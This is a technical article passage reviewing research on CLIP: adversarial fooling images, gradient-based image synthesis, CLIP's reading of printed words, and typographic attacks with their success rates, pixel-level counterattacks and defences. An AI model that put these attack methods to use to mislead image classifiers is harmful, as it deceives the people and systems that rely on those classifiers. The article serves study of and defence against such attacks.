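The last column is a fairer test than the middle one, because the search had tuned the middle column's images to the old scores, and many changes to the scoring might have lowered their scores. With a new search against the shifted model, the share of photographs that the images outscored fell by 37 to 59 percentage points. This large reduction supports the link with the modality gap. But halving the gap did not remove the problem, since a single unnatural image still outscored between 39 and 63 per cent of the real photographs across 25 categories.

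Retraining had a similar result. The team trained CLIP for one pass through ImageNet to match noise and freshly evolved fooling images to a special label. Noise and the original fooling image then scored well below photographs, but the team searched again from scratch and found a new image that scored about as high as the average photograph. They had more success with a separate network that detects altered pictures. It was right 99 per cent of the time, though its training and test images came from the same search method.

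CLIP's vector for the altered picture had a cosine of only 0.29 with its vector for the original, while two unrelated photographs average 0.47 in Liang and colleagues' data. Changing each colour value by at most 15 levels therefore moved the vector further than replacing the picture with an unrelated photograph typically would. Limits of 10 levels or less gave poor results.

The team also blurred one square at a time, 75 pixels wide in a 336-pixel-wide image. Wherever the square was, an optimised image's score with the paintings' titles fell by 0.1 to 0.2. The scores of real paintings fell less, by an amount that depended on what the square covered. The optimised image's high score evidently comes from a fragile pattern that extends over the whole image, the kind that averaging over altered copies should discourage.

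### Recognisable scenes from pixels alone

Direct Ascent Synthesis, Fort and Whitaker's method, raises the CLIP score without any generator and produces volcanoes, city streets and flags. It builds the picture as a sum of components at different resolutions:

$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}U_r P_r\Big).$$

Here $P_r$ is a picture of $r$ by $r$ pixels, and $U_r$ enlarges it to full size. The resolutions run from 1×1, a single colour for the whole picture, to 224×224. The tanh function keeps the result within the range of displayable colours. The program adjusts all the components at the same time.

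The 224×224 component could produce practically any picture by itself, so the sum doesn't restrict which pictures are possible, as VQGAN's decoder does. It does change the path of the search, and therefore which of the many high-scoring pictures the program finds.

At each step, the program makes 32 copies of the picture, shifts each one by up to 56 pixels in each direction and adds random noise. It scores the copies with three ViT-B/32 CLIP models. One is OpenAI's, and the other two are from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation, and were trained on different datasets. The program averages the gradients and takes a plain gradient step. The picture is finished after 100 steps, which take seconds on a single graphics processor.

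Fort and Whitaker compare three pictures to show what each part of the method contributes. Raw pixels alone gave an adversarial texture. Adding the altered copies and the three CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent scene. Adding the sum of resolutions as well made the picture look natural. The paper reports that neither the altered copies nor the sum is enough alone, but that a single CLIP model is sufficient and the other two improve the result only slightly.

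Croce and colleagues' results suggest that altered copies can do more than this. They searched over ordinary pixels with an ordinary CLIP model, using 32 copies per step, and got recognisable images without a sum of resolutions. Their search took 1,000 steps, ten times as many, and it changed the copies' colours and cut pieces out of them as well as shifting them. It also used a different CLIP model. So the sum of resolutions is one effective way to find recognisable pictures, but its only advantage may be speed.

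Almost all the evidence for Direct Ascent Synthesis is visual. The paper shows 18 pictures for varied prompts, four separate runs for each of two scenes, a set of flags, and some edits and reconstructions. Fort and Whitaker report no human ratings and no check with a held-out scorer, and they say quality varies between runs and prompts. The program also steered the 18 pictures with extra prompts. It added the vector for "octane render, unreal engine, ray tracing, volumetric lighting" with a weight of 0.3, subtracted the one for "multiple exposure", and used another negative prompt to keep written words out.

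The paper also reports, in passing, that some CLIP models were "particularly bad at being turned into generators", for no obvious reason. This fits poorly with its broader claim that every discriminative model (one trained to recognise or match, like CLIP) contains the seeds of a generative one. It also means that a failed picture is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. The failing models may represent volcanoes less well, but it is at least as likely that their gradients misdirect this particular search.

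### The same search on a robust CLIP

Croce and colleagues left the search as it was and changed the model. A robust CLIP is a CLIP model with further training, so that small adversarial changes to an image move its output less. Their main version uses a method called FARE. If $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original image encoder and $\phi$ the one in training, FARE lowers

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\big\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2.$$

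For each photograph $x$, training first searches for the small change $\delta$ that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output for the unchanged photograph. It then adjusts the new encoder to reduce that distance. No colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$, here 4 levels out of 255. Training took two passes through ImageNet's photographs and did not use the labels. Because the new encoder is trained to match the original encoder's outputs, it still works with CLIP's original text encoder.

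They then searched for images that match a text, using the same objective and settings for both models. Each search took 500 steps from a grey square, without altered copies, a sum of resolutions or a generator. The only restriction was a loose limit on the total change, equivalent to each colour value typically changing by about a quarter of its full range. The ordinary model produced mostly noise, while the robust model produced pictures with clearly recognisable features of what the text described, including famous paintings and public figures.

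The team measured the difference only for searches that aimed at a photograph's vector. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the original photographs and the images the search found, as scored by three models. TeCoA is another way to make CLIP robust, but it uses ImageNet's labels.

| Model used in the search | Scored by ordinary CLIP | Scored by robust CLIP (FARE) | Scored by DINO |
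|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Robust CLIP (FARE) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Robust CLIP (TeCoA) | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

DINO, which was not used in these searches, gave the robust models' images much higher scores for similarity to the photographs than it gave the noise, and a person would agree. Ordinary CLIP reversed the order, scoring its own noise at 0.99 and the images with a recognisable subject at 0.70 or less. The comparison isn't quite even, since Croce and colleagues had optimised the noise for ordinary CLIP and the other images for different models. Still, a recognisable picture need not score near the top of ordinary CLIP's scale.

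Training against changes of 4 levels probably helps a search that changes the picture much more than that because the search consists of many small steps. On an ordinary model, the quickest way to raise the score at each step is to add a faint pattern that means nothing to a person. Robust training makes such patterns less effective, so the steps that still raise the score well are more often visible changes. This fits earlier findings that robust image classifiers have gradients people can interpret more easily.

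The further training seems unlikely to have added the paintings and public figures to the model. If it had, the pictures would reveal little about the original CLIP. FARE uses no labels or captions and trains the encoder to reproduce the original model's outputs, so the link between a person's name and a face must come from CLIP's first training. The team also got recognisable images from ordinary CLIP with altered copies, which suggests that much of the content was already there, though these images were noisier and less clear than the robust model's.

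The robust models classify ordinary photographs less accurately. But when people judged which of two images looks more like a third, the FARE model's choices matched theirs in 90.6 per cent of cases, compared with 87.2 per cent for the ordinary model it came from. A picture made with a robust model therefore shows the associations of a model somewhat different from the ordinary one.

### What comes from the constraints and what from CLIP

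Fort and Whitaker point out that their pictures have the frequency statistics of natural images. In a typical photograph, broad areas of light and dark account for much more of the variation than fine detail does, and the power of a pattern with frequency $f$ falls roughly as $1/f^2$. They take the same fall in their pictures as a sign that their method guides the search towards natural images.

The construction may produce this spectrum without any help from CLIP. If $\nabla$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the sum inside the tanh, one step of size $\eta$ changes that sum by

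$$\eta\sum_r U_r U_r^{\top}\nabla.$$

The operation $U_r^{\top}$ adds up the gradient over blocks of about $(224/r)^2$ pixels. Where neighbouring pixels call for the same change, the total is large, and where they call for opposite changes, they cancel. A pattern with $k$ light-dark cycles across the picture needs a component of at least $2k$ by $2k$ pixels, so only those components can carry it. If the sum includes every whole-number resolution, they amplify the pattern by about

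$$\sum_{r=2k}^{224}\Big(\frac{224}{r}\Big)^2\approx\frac{224^2}{2k}$$

as long as it is much coarser than single pixels. The amplitude thus falls as $1/k$ and the power as $1/k^2$. Even a gradient with equal strength at all frequencies, like random noise, would give a picture with roughly the spectrum of a photograph. This is a simplified calculation that ignores the tanh and any change in the gradient from step to step. It still suggests that the natural spectrum is mostly a product of the sum of resolutions and is poor evidence of what CLIP has learned.

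Smoothness also comes from the constraints, and it does not guarantee that the changes that raise the score are visible. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, ran a search that used no text. Asperti computed CLIP vectors for a mixed collection of human and AI-generated paintings and found the direction in which they vary most, which largely separates the two kinds. The search then altered finished AI-generated paintings to move their vectors along this direction. It kept every change below 5 per cent of the colour range and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

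In four examples, the vectors moved by 0.21 to 0.47. For comparison, these paintings started between −0.45 and 0.03 along the main direction. The altered paintings looked almost exactly like the originals. The examples may be unusually favourable, since a later table in the paper gives an average movement of only 0.079 across the whole collection of AI-generated paintings, possibly with stricter settings. The 5 per cent limit also kept the changes faint. Asperti adds that faint changes can be enough to move the vectors even when the search has to keep those changes smooth. A smooth, recognisable picture from Direct Ascent Synthesis could therefore get part of its score from faint patterns alongside the visible scene. Testing it with a held-out scorer would be one way to find out.

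The subject of a picture, however, has to come from CLIP. The sum of resolutions, the shifts and the noise are the same for every prompt, so they cannot explain a consistent difference between the pictures for two prompts, such as one showing a volcano and the other Cambridge on a winter night. The flags are the clearest example. The constraints don't favour a white cross on red for Switzerland over any other simple design, yet the flags in the paper are recognisable, though far from perfect.

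It is harder to tell how much of the composition comes from CLIP. Fort and Whitaker credit CLIP with a learned understanding of how scenes are arranged, because a volcano in their pictures stands in a plausible landscape. But the sum of resolutions favours large, coherent areas whatever the prompt, and random shifts of up to 56 pixels make it difficult for the search to rely on exact positions. Fort and Whitaker did not run the method with an untrained network in place of CLIP, which would have shown how much order these constraints produce on their own.

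## Why do the pictures spell out their prompts?

CLIP-guided pictures often contain the words of their own prompts. *CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) includes early examples, and its method has no trained generator that could have learned the shapes of letters. It draws with Bézier curves, which are smooth lines defined by a few control points. In the paper's main comparison, a drawing starts as 256 curves at random positions on a white background, each with its own thickness, colour and transparency. At each step, the program turns the curves into pixels, makes eight randomly tilted and cropped copies, and adjusts the curves to raise the copies' CLIP scores. A run takes 250 steps and about a minute.

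The drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie" has letters resembling "Yeti" in the top right corner. "Third Eye" has shapes like the words "third" and "eye" scattered across it, and "Hashtag" repeats the word many times. The drawing for "What do you look like, CLIPDraw?" shows a smiling face followed by something close to "CLIPDRAW". CLIPDraw was new, so CLIP is unlikely to have learned those letters from pictures with that name. Frans and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the behaviour, so the examples don't show how common it is.

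Pen strokes make letters easy to draw, but letters also appear in pictures from VQGAN+CLIP, which uses no strokes, so strokes can't be the whole explanation. The methods have CLIP in common. Averaging over altered copies makes many adversarial textures harder to find, but it does little to suppress words, which stay legible after a shift, a crop or a slight tilt. It may even encourage repetition, because a word written all over the picture raises the CLIP score of nearly every crop, not just the crops that include one corner.

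### What CLIP does with a picture of a word

A written word could raise CLIP's score in two ways. CLIP might match the letters to the spelling of the prompt, or it might treat a picture of the word "playground" somewhat like a picture of a playground. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) tested both possibilities.

To test the second possibility, they classified photographs without the text encoder. They printed category names on a white background, passed these pictures through the image encoder, and assigned each photograph to the printed name with the closest vector. This method correctly classified 15.58 per cent of photographs in Places365, a collection of 365 kinds of scene, and 10.58 per cent in ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Guessing would be right about 0.27 per cent of the time in Places365 and 0.1 per cent in ImageNet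 (the paper's table appears to have these two figures swapped). With the text encoder and the plain category names, the same model reached 37 per cent in Places365 and 57 per cent in ImageNet.

The image encoder therefore represents a printed word and the thing it names as slightly similar. Some of the matches may not involve meaning at all, since a photograph of a bakery or a bar often includes a sign with that word. *Language-biased image classification* (2022) found no such link when it added category words to pictures. The words disturbed CLIP's classifications whether or not their meaning was related to the picture, and the encoder did not represent words and images in a shared way. The two findings are compatible if the link is weak, because it could then produce matches well above chance without visibly changing how much the words interfere with classification.

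CLIP is much better at matching spelling. Materzyńska and colleagues printed 20,000 English words and 20,000 nonsense strings of three to eight random letters. Given a picture of a real word, CLIP picked the right text out of 20,000 76 per cent of the time. For nonsense strings it was right 62 per cent of the time, although it had probably never seen most of them. CLIP must therefore recognise letters or groups of letters, and it can match them to a text even when they have no meaning.

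CLIP scores a bare word on a plain background about as highly as an ordinary picture with a fitting caption, so a search for high scores unsurprisingly finds words. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) printed single words on plain backgrounds and scored each picture with its own word. The average for OpenAI's CLIP was 0.317. In LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-text pairs from the web, images without any writing averaged 0.322 with their captions, even though the collection's builders had already discarded pairs that scored below 0.28. The comparison is rough because single words are not captions.

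A second CLIP model would be a poor held-out scorer for this. OpenCLIP's version, trained on LAION-2B, gave the printed words an even higher average score, 0.368. Unlike adversarial textures, which often depend on the particular model, rendered text (letters or words drawn inside a picture) scores well with both models, and a person can see why it matches.

### Separating spelling from seeing

Materzyńska and colleagues then tried to separate information about written words from the other information in CLIP's vectors. Each vector in their tests had 512 numbers. Multiplying it by a suitable matrix $W$ gives a shorter vector, called a projection, which keeps some directions of the original space and discards the others. They trained one matrix to "learn to spell" and another to "forget to spell", without changing CLIP itself.

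Each training example has five parts: a photograph $x_i$, its label $y_i$, a picture $x_t$ of a random word or nonsense string, the same string as text $y_t$, and a copy $x_{it}$ of the photograph with the string printed on it. For any two parts, let $\ell(a,b)$ be the contrastive loss after projection, which is low when matching pairs are closer together than mismatched ones. The six losses fall into two groups:

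$$L_{\text{see}}=\ell(x_i,y_i)+\ell(x_{it},y_i)+\ell(x_{it},x_i),$$

$$L_{\text{read}}=\ell(x_t,y_t)+\ell(x_{it},y_t)+\ell(x_{it},x_t).$$

The two matrices minimise opposite combinations:

$$L_{\text{forget}}=L_{\text{see}}-L_{\text{read}}+\gamma\,\|I-WW^{\top}\|,$$

$$L_{\text{spell}}=L_{\text{read}}-L_{\text{see}}+\gamma\,\|I-WW^{\top}\|.$$

Training the "forget" matrix thus pulls the photograph with a printed string towards the clean photograph and its label, and makes the string harder to identify. The last term keeps $W$ close to orthogonal, so $W$ selects directions without stretching some more than others. After comparing combinations, the team kept four of the six losses for each final matrix. The "spell" matrix worked best with an output of 64 numbers, and the "forget" matrix with 256.

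The table shows how often each version found the right match in the validation data, in per cent.

| Task | Original CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to its label | 56.7 | 0.2 | 50.4 |
| Photograph with a printed word to the object's label | 33.0 | 0.1 | 40.6 |
| Picture of a real word to the word | 76.3 | 91.9 | 1.4 |
| Picture of a nonsense string to the string | 61.9 | 88.2 | 0.1 |

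The spelling projection discards seven eighths of the dimensions and works better than the full vector for reading text, but it barely works for recognising photographs. Its training penalised recognition, but when the team trained on a single spelling loss without that penalty, accuracy on photographs was still only 1 per cent. Most of the information CLIP uses for reading evidently lies in a small set of directions that contribute little to recognising objects.

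Removing CLIP's ability to spell lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by about six percentage points, perhaps because printed words help to identify some objects, or because doing so discarded half of the dimensions.

The team also used VQGAN+CLIP to make pictures from 1,000 English words and 1,000 nonsense strings, running each prompt once with CLIP's ordinary vectors and once with each projection. They then ran a text-recognition program on the pictures and counted a detection if the text covered more than 10 per cent of the picture and shared at least two letters with the prompt.

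The detection rate was 25.43 per cent higher with the spelling projection than with ordinary CLIP, and 54.92 per cent higher than with the forgetting projection. These are probably percentage points, in which case at least 29 per cent of ordinary CLIP's pictures contained writing that counted as a detection. Those pictures didn't necessarily spell their prompts correctly, because many unrelated words share two letters. The differences between the three versions are more reliable, since the same detection rule applied to all of them.

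Ordinary VQGAN+CLIP was more likely to produce text when the prompt was a nonsense string, which gives it nothing else to depict. The forgetting projection also had less effect on these prompts. Its pictures still contained text-like texture, though the shapes looked more like Asian scripts than Latin letters.

For "peas", "time", "focus" and "police", ordinary CLIP produced pictures with both the subject and some of the letters, while the forgetting projection produced the subject without the letters. So at least for these prompts, a missing visual concept does not explain the letters. Orthogonality was essential, because without it the forgetting projection produced the same red pattern for every prompt.

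Two further tests used photographs of real writing, although the projections were trained only on computer-printed text. One measured how well CLIP identifies words in cropped photographs, such as those of signs. A spelling projection with 128 numbers chose the right word out of 1,000 in 67.7 per cent of cases, close to the 69.4 per cent for the full vector. The other test used photographs of 20 objects with misleading labels attached (180 photographs according to the text, 200 according to a figure caption). CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4 per cent of them, and the forgetting projection raised this to 77.2 per cent.

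Materzyńska and colleagues acknowledge that some pictures still contain text after the forgetting projection, and that the spelling projection often produces legible but misspelled words. Still, the tests show that the forgetting projection can greatly reduce the writing without losing the scene.

### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

CLIP was never explicitly taught to read, but reading helps it do its training task. Suppose a batch contains several book covers whose captions give their titles. If the covers look alike, the printed title is the surest way to match each cover to its caption. The contrastive loss rewards correct matches regardless of which image features CLIP uses to make them.

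Images that contain words from their captions are common on the web. Lin and colleagues ran a text-recognition program on the 1.99 billion LAION-2B images they could retrieve and found writing in 54.6 per cent of them. In about 61 per cent of the images with writing, the caption repeated at least one visible word. They call these captions "parrot captions". Over the whole collection, 15.4 per cent of caption words were visible in the image, or 30.5 per cent counting near matches to allow for recognition errors.

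*T-MARS* (2023) reports a similar result from a much smaller sample of LAION images, checked by hand. About 40 per cent of the images contained text related to the caption. In roughly half of those, 20.7 per cent of the sample, nothing else in the image matched the caption.

OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so these figures only suggest what the data may have been like. The LAION-2B figures are probably too high, because the dataset's builders selected pairs by their score with OpenAI's CLIP, which already favoured images with matching text. Lin and colleagues therefore also examined Conceptual 12M, a web collection whose makers used fixed rules instead of CLIP. In that collection, 37.1 per cent of the images contained writing, and 6.2 per cent of caption words were visible in the images, or 16.8 per cent counting near matches. Parrot captions are thus common even in data selected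 without CLIP, but selecting by CLIP score probably makes them more common.

To measure how much the writing adds to the score, the team erased the words and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. The average score of images with writing fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing similarly shaped areas at random positions lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words, not from damage to the image.

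The strongest evidence that parrot captions teach CLIP to read comes from retraining. Lin and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on different selections of three million image-caption pairs. Models trained only on images with writing were better at matching printed words, but worse at recognising objects, than models trained on a random selection or on images without writing. With one type of image encoder, ImageNet accuracy was 20.4 per cent after training on random pairs, 22.8 per cent on images without writing, and 7.1 per cent on images with writing.

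Another comparison used only images that contained writing and varied whether the captions repeated it. When no visible word appeared in the caption, the model reached 19.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, close to the result for random pairs. When every caption word was visible in the image, accuracy fell to 1.2 per cent. Writing in the image therefore had little effect by itself, but a model that could identify every pair by its words learned almost nothing about objects. The captions in the second case were also shorter on average, which may explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it.

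Finally, the team removed every image with detected writing from LAION-2B, kept the pairs that also met standards for CLIP score and appearance, and trained a full-sized model on the remaining 107 million. When this model compared images of printed words with the same words as text, its average score was 0.163, about half that of OpenAI's CLIP. It recognised 52.6 per cent of ImageNet's photographs, compared with 63.3 per cent for OpenAI's model, which was trained on almost four times as many pairs. Generating images with the new model would directly test whether parrot captions are the main cause. If they are, its pictures should contain far fewer words from their prompts.

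### Keeping the words out

Filtering the data requires training a new CLIP. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) changes only the text given to an existing CLIP. A typographic attack adds written words to an image so that a model classifies it by the words instead of the object. The defence is a single learned vector that acts like an extra word before the object's name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog".

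They trained this vector on photographs and on copies of those photographs with a wrong label printed on them. The defence loss trains the vector to make CLIP classify the labelled copy by its object. The identity loss keeps the probabilities for the clean photograph close to those that CLIP gives without the prefix. The total loss is the defence loss plus three times the identity loss. Without the identity loss, average accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 60.9 to 55.4 per cent.

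Azuma and Matsui compared the prefix with the forgetting projection and with PAINT, a method that retrains the image encoder on labelled pictures and then mixes the new weights with the old. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Ordinary images | Computer-printed wrong labels | Wrong labels in real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 34.6 | 46.8 |
| Forget to spell | 49.5 | 37.4 | 63.6 |
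| PAINT | 59.6 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9 | 44.2 | 64.5 |

The prefix did best on real photographs and lost the least on ordinary images, where the forgetting projection lost 12 percentage points. Since the prefix only changes the text vector, someone making pictures could add it to a prompt just as they would add "unreal engine". But it might not work as well, because it was trained on photographs that always contained a real object, whereas a search can fill the whole picture with lettering.

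Other defences switch off the parts of the image encoder that process written words. Many CLIP models are built from layers of attention heads, which each gather information from selected areas of the image. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found that information about written words appears abruptly in the second half of the layers, while information about objects builds up gradually. They ranked the heads by how strongly each attends to areas with writing, then switched them off one by one as long as this improved accuracy on images with wrong labels and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than 1 percentage point. They switched off at most 10.1 per cent of the heads, and the largest gain in accuracy on any set of images with wrong labels was 31 percentage points.

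In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) selected the heads without labelled images. Their best result on the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues, averaged over five OpenCLIP models, was 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 45.6 per cent without a defence and 67.8 per cent with Defense-Prefix. The gains on other sets of photographs were smaller, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 1 point.

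These results support the view that reading is largely separable from recognition inside the network, not only in its output. But they come from photographs with fixed labels. Guided synthesis is a harder test because the search can find any lettering the remaining heads still respond to.

People who make pictures have mostly used a simpler remedy, the negative prompt. Frans and colleagues tried this in 2021. When they penalised "Words and text" with a weight of 0.3, the drawing for "Hashtag" had fewer words and showed a group of faces like those on social media. They also reported that negative prompts often made no noticeable difference and that it was hard to find ones that worked consistently.

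Four years later, Fort and Whitaker still had to subtract a text vector in Direct Ascent Synthesis, their method without a generator. The method combines three CLIP models, but this evidently did not solve the problem. They subtracted the vector for "Optical Character Recognition", the technical name for reading text in images, to stop CLIP "from spelling out the semantic content" of the prompt. The weight was 0.3 for their main set of pictures and 0.6 for the volcanoes and views of Cambridge.

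A heavier weight also moves the target further from the prompt, by about 17 degrees at 0.3 and 37 degrees at 0.6 if the two texts are unrelated. CLIP can still read, and as with "blur", leaving out the words is only one way to reduce the penalty. The forgetting projection is more direct because it removes most of the spelling information before the program computes the score.

### Is writing the word a mistake?

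A picture that spells out its prompt is often a correct answer by the standard of CLIP's training. CLIP was trained to match images with the text that came with them, and the caption "peas" fits a packet with "peas" printed on it as well as it fits a bowl of peas. Materzyńska and colleagues suggest that CLIP confuses written words with the things they name because products, signs and labels often show the two together. For a nonsense string such as "vfnpcd", the letters are the only sensible thing to draw. An abstract word like "economics" has no single appearance, so writing it is also a reasonable solution.

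Reading the text in images is also useful. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that can write captions, on different selections of web data. Training on images with writing raised its score for describing pictures that contain text from 53.7 to 92.1, but lowered its score for ordinary pictures from 115.6 to 108.9. Both scores measure agreement with human captions. Lin and colleagues point out that slogans and brand logos consist of text, so a model that ignored all writing would miss what images of them show. But a name on a bag is a distraction if the caption is about the bag.

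Someone who types "a photo of peas" wants to see the vegetable, so the letters are a fault. Both the appearance of peas and the written word can raise CLIP's score, and because the score is a single number, it doesn't show how much comes from each. This matters when the picture is used as evidence of what CLIP has learned. The letters "peas" show that CLIP connects a spelling with a text, but only the rest of the picture can show what it has learned about how peas look. The forgetting projection removes most of the letters, which makes the rest easier to judge.

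The case is clearer when the writing contradicts the object, as when CLIP takes an apple for an iPod because of a paper label.

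## How easily does a written word override what a picture shows?

The apple with the paper label comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of single neurons in CLIP's image encoder by Goh, Olah and colleagues. OpenAI published it in March 2021, two months after CLIP. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. When the team found that CLIP used writing to classify images, he suggested attacking it with misleading words. The team called these "typographic attacks" and linked them to neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name.

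### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

A neuron in an artificial network is a number that a layer computes from its input, and it responds to a picture if the picture makes that number large. In 2005, neuroscientists described neurons in the human brain that responded to one person, such as the actress Halle Berry, in photographs, drawings and images of her name. Goh and colleagues found similar neurons in CLIP. One responds to people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of him, spiders, and a picture of the word "spider". In an older image classifier, a neuron for people responded to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to writing.

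The team looked at the photographs that activated each neuron most, made pictures for it by activation maximization, and tested which English words activated it when shown as images. By their own judgement, 76 per cent of a sample of 50 neurons from the encoder's last convolutional layer had a clear meaning, and a further 18 per cent had several. With only 50 neurons, the confidence interval for the first figure is 64 to 88 per cent.

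Goh and colleagues tested a few neurons more strictly. For one that responds to Donald Trump, they collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand. Over 90 per cent of the images with the strongest responses (more than 30 standard deviations above zero) related to Trump. Images of associates such as Mike Pence produced weaker responses. The neuron therefore represents something more like a topic than a single person, a description Goh and colleagues also prefer.

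Activation maximization works poorly for such neurons, because the search mixes everything the neuron responds to or settles on one kind of image. Goh developed a variant that steers the search towards a theme, such as faces or text. It starts with a simple classifier, with weights $w$, that distinguishes images of the theme from ordinary photographs by the output $g(x)$ of an early layer. If $f(g(x))$ is the neuron's activation, the search then raises

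$$f(g(x))+w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big).$$

The product in the large brackets estimates how much each early feature contributes to the activation. The second term therefore rewards features that belong to the theme and also activate the neuron. A picture made with the text theme contains letters partly because the search rewards them, but the network determines which letters appear. In an early picture for a neuron that responds to South Africa, the team found the word "Imbewu", and only then learned that it was the title of a South African television drama.

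The image encoder connects printed words by both meaning and spelling. The team computed vectors for pictures of words, subtracted the average over many words, and looked for the nearest neighbours. For "Jesus" these included "Christ", "God" and "Bible". For "France" they began with "French", "Francis" and "Paris", followed by common French words such as "les" and "des". Some neurons respond only to spelling, such as the ending "-ing". CLIP often recognised non-Latin scripts, but the team found no case in which it connected a word in one of these scripts with its meaning.

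### Typographic attacks on a thousand photographs

One CLIP neuron responds to both piggy banks and a row of three dollar signs. OpenAI got CLIP to classify a poodle as a piggy bank by writing dollar signs over a photograph of the dog. Vice's *ultra sophisticated computer vision defeated by pen and paper* reports that the same trick worked on a chainsaw, horse chestnuts and vaulted ceilings.

Those are selected examples. To measure how often the attacks work, Goh and colleagues wrote each text in the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how many CLIP then classified as the target category.

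| Target category | Text added | Pixels changed | Photographs that changed to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The dollar signs failed on most photographs. Even these rates are higher than an arbitrary word would achieve, because the team searched for effective texts. They found some by examining neurons that respond strongly to writing and others by trying the short names of ImageNet's categories.

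The success rates come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled photographs and uses only the image encoder's output. Without added text, it classified 74.2 per cent of the photographs correctly. The probe doesn't use the text encoder, so an added word can't change the classification by matching the spelling of a label. Real bins often have "trash" written on them, so the probe could have learned the word as a visual cue, regardless of its meaning. That is much less plausible for "meow" and Siamese cats. The image encoder therefore seems to connect at least some words to the things they suggest, and more strongly than the average results for printed category names in the previous section indicate.

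A successful attack can produce a very confident answer. In one example, the word "pizza" on a photograph of a chihuahua gave a probability of 83.7 per cent for pizza and 1.5 per cent for chihuahua. But without the word, the photograph had given only 17.5 per cent for chihuahua, with most of the rest divided among other small dogs, so the word did not override a confident answer.

The same team found that handwriting on a piece of paper can also mislead CLIP. They compare this with the Stroop effect, in which people name the ink colour of a word more slowly if the word names a different colour. CLIP can't take longer to avoid a mistake, as people can, and it made many errors on these images.

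### Words against faint pixel changes

Pixel changes too faint for a person to notice can alter CLIP's answer, as written words can. Days after OpenAI's announcement, Stanislav Fort, who later co-wrote *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, compared the two kinds of change in *Pixels still beat text*. He used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. He wrote the category names by hand and pasted scans of them onto the pictures.

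CLIP classified 87.37 per cent of the 10,000 test pictures correctly without stickers. With the correct name pasted on each one, it made no mistakes. The stickers had in effect turned the task into recognising one of ten words.

A sticker with the wrong word on it usually changed CLIP's answer to that word. Fort then altered the pixels along the gradient of a third category's probability, typically for fewer than 100 steps, and the answer changed again. Correct stickers did not prevent this, even though they had made ordinary classification perfect. When he added another sticker, the answer changed to the word on it, and another round of pixel changes reversed that too.

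Fort also restricted which pixels the attack could change. In one example, a picture of a bird had a sticker with the word "deer", and the attack's target label was "automobile". Changing the whole picture gave "automobile" a probability of 98 per cent, and changing only the area outside the sticker gave 96 per cent. Changes of the same strength within the sticker often failed. Some mainly weakened the word's effect, which raised the probability of the real object. Reading may be harder to disrupt than object recognition, but Fort acknowledges that the sticker also has fewer pixels to change.

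When Fort moved an altered sticker to a new picture, CLIP named the real object, so neither the sticker's word nor its pixel pattern determined the answer. The pattern evidently depended on the picture he had made it for. An ordinary word works on many pictures and requires only a pen, whereas the pixel changes require access to CLIP's weights. Fort shows individual examples of the pixel attacks but gives no success rate, so the comparison is less precise than the results for correct stickers.

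### Turning labelled apples back into pictures

When CLIP classifies an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod, the label might have removed the apple from CLIP's vector. Or the vector might still represent the apple but match the category name "iPod" more closely because of the label. The classification doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the output is limited to a single category name and can't be "an apple with a note that reads iPod".

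Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, tested this with unCLIP, the system behind OpenAI's DALL-E 2. unCLIP includes a decoder, a diffusion model trained to generate pictures from CLIP's image vectors. CLIP guidance searches for a picture that matches a vector, whereas this decoder produces one directly. Given the vector of a photograph, it generates new pictures that keep what the vector represents and vary the rest.

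In "Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents", an apple labelled "iPod" was shown to a CLIP model, which gave a probability of 99.98 per cent for "iPod" and 0.02 per cent for "Granny Smith". The decoder, which generates images from CLIP's image embeddings, still drew apples with high probability and never drew an iPod. The label "pizza" had much less effect on the same CLIP model, which gave 94.33 per cent for "Granny Smith" and 5.66 per cent for "pizza".

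As in the earlier example of the cat and the dog, the 99.98 per cent may reflect only a small difference in CLIP score. With the usual logit scale, the log of the odds between the two names is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{iPod})}{P(\text{Granny Smith})}=100\,\hat g\cdot(\hat f_{\text{iPod}}-\hat f_{\text{Granny Smith}}).$$

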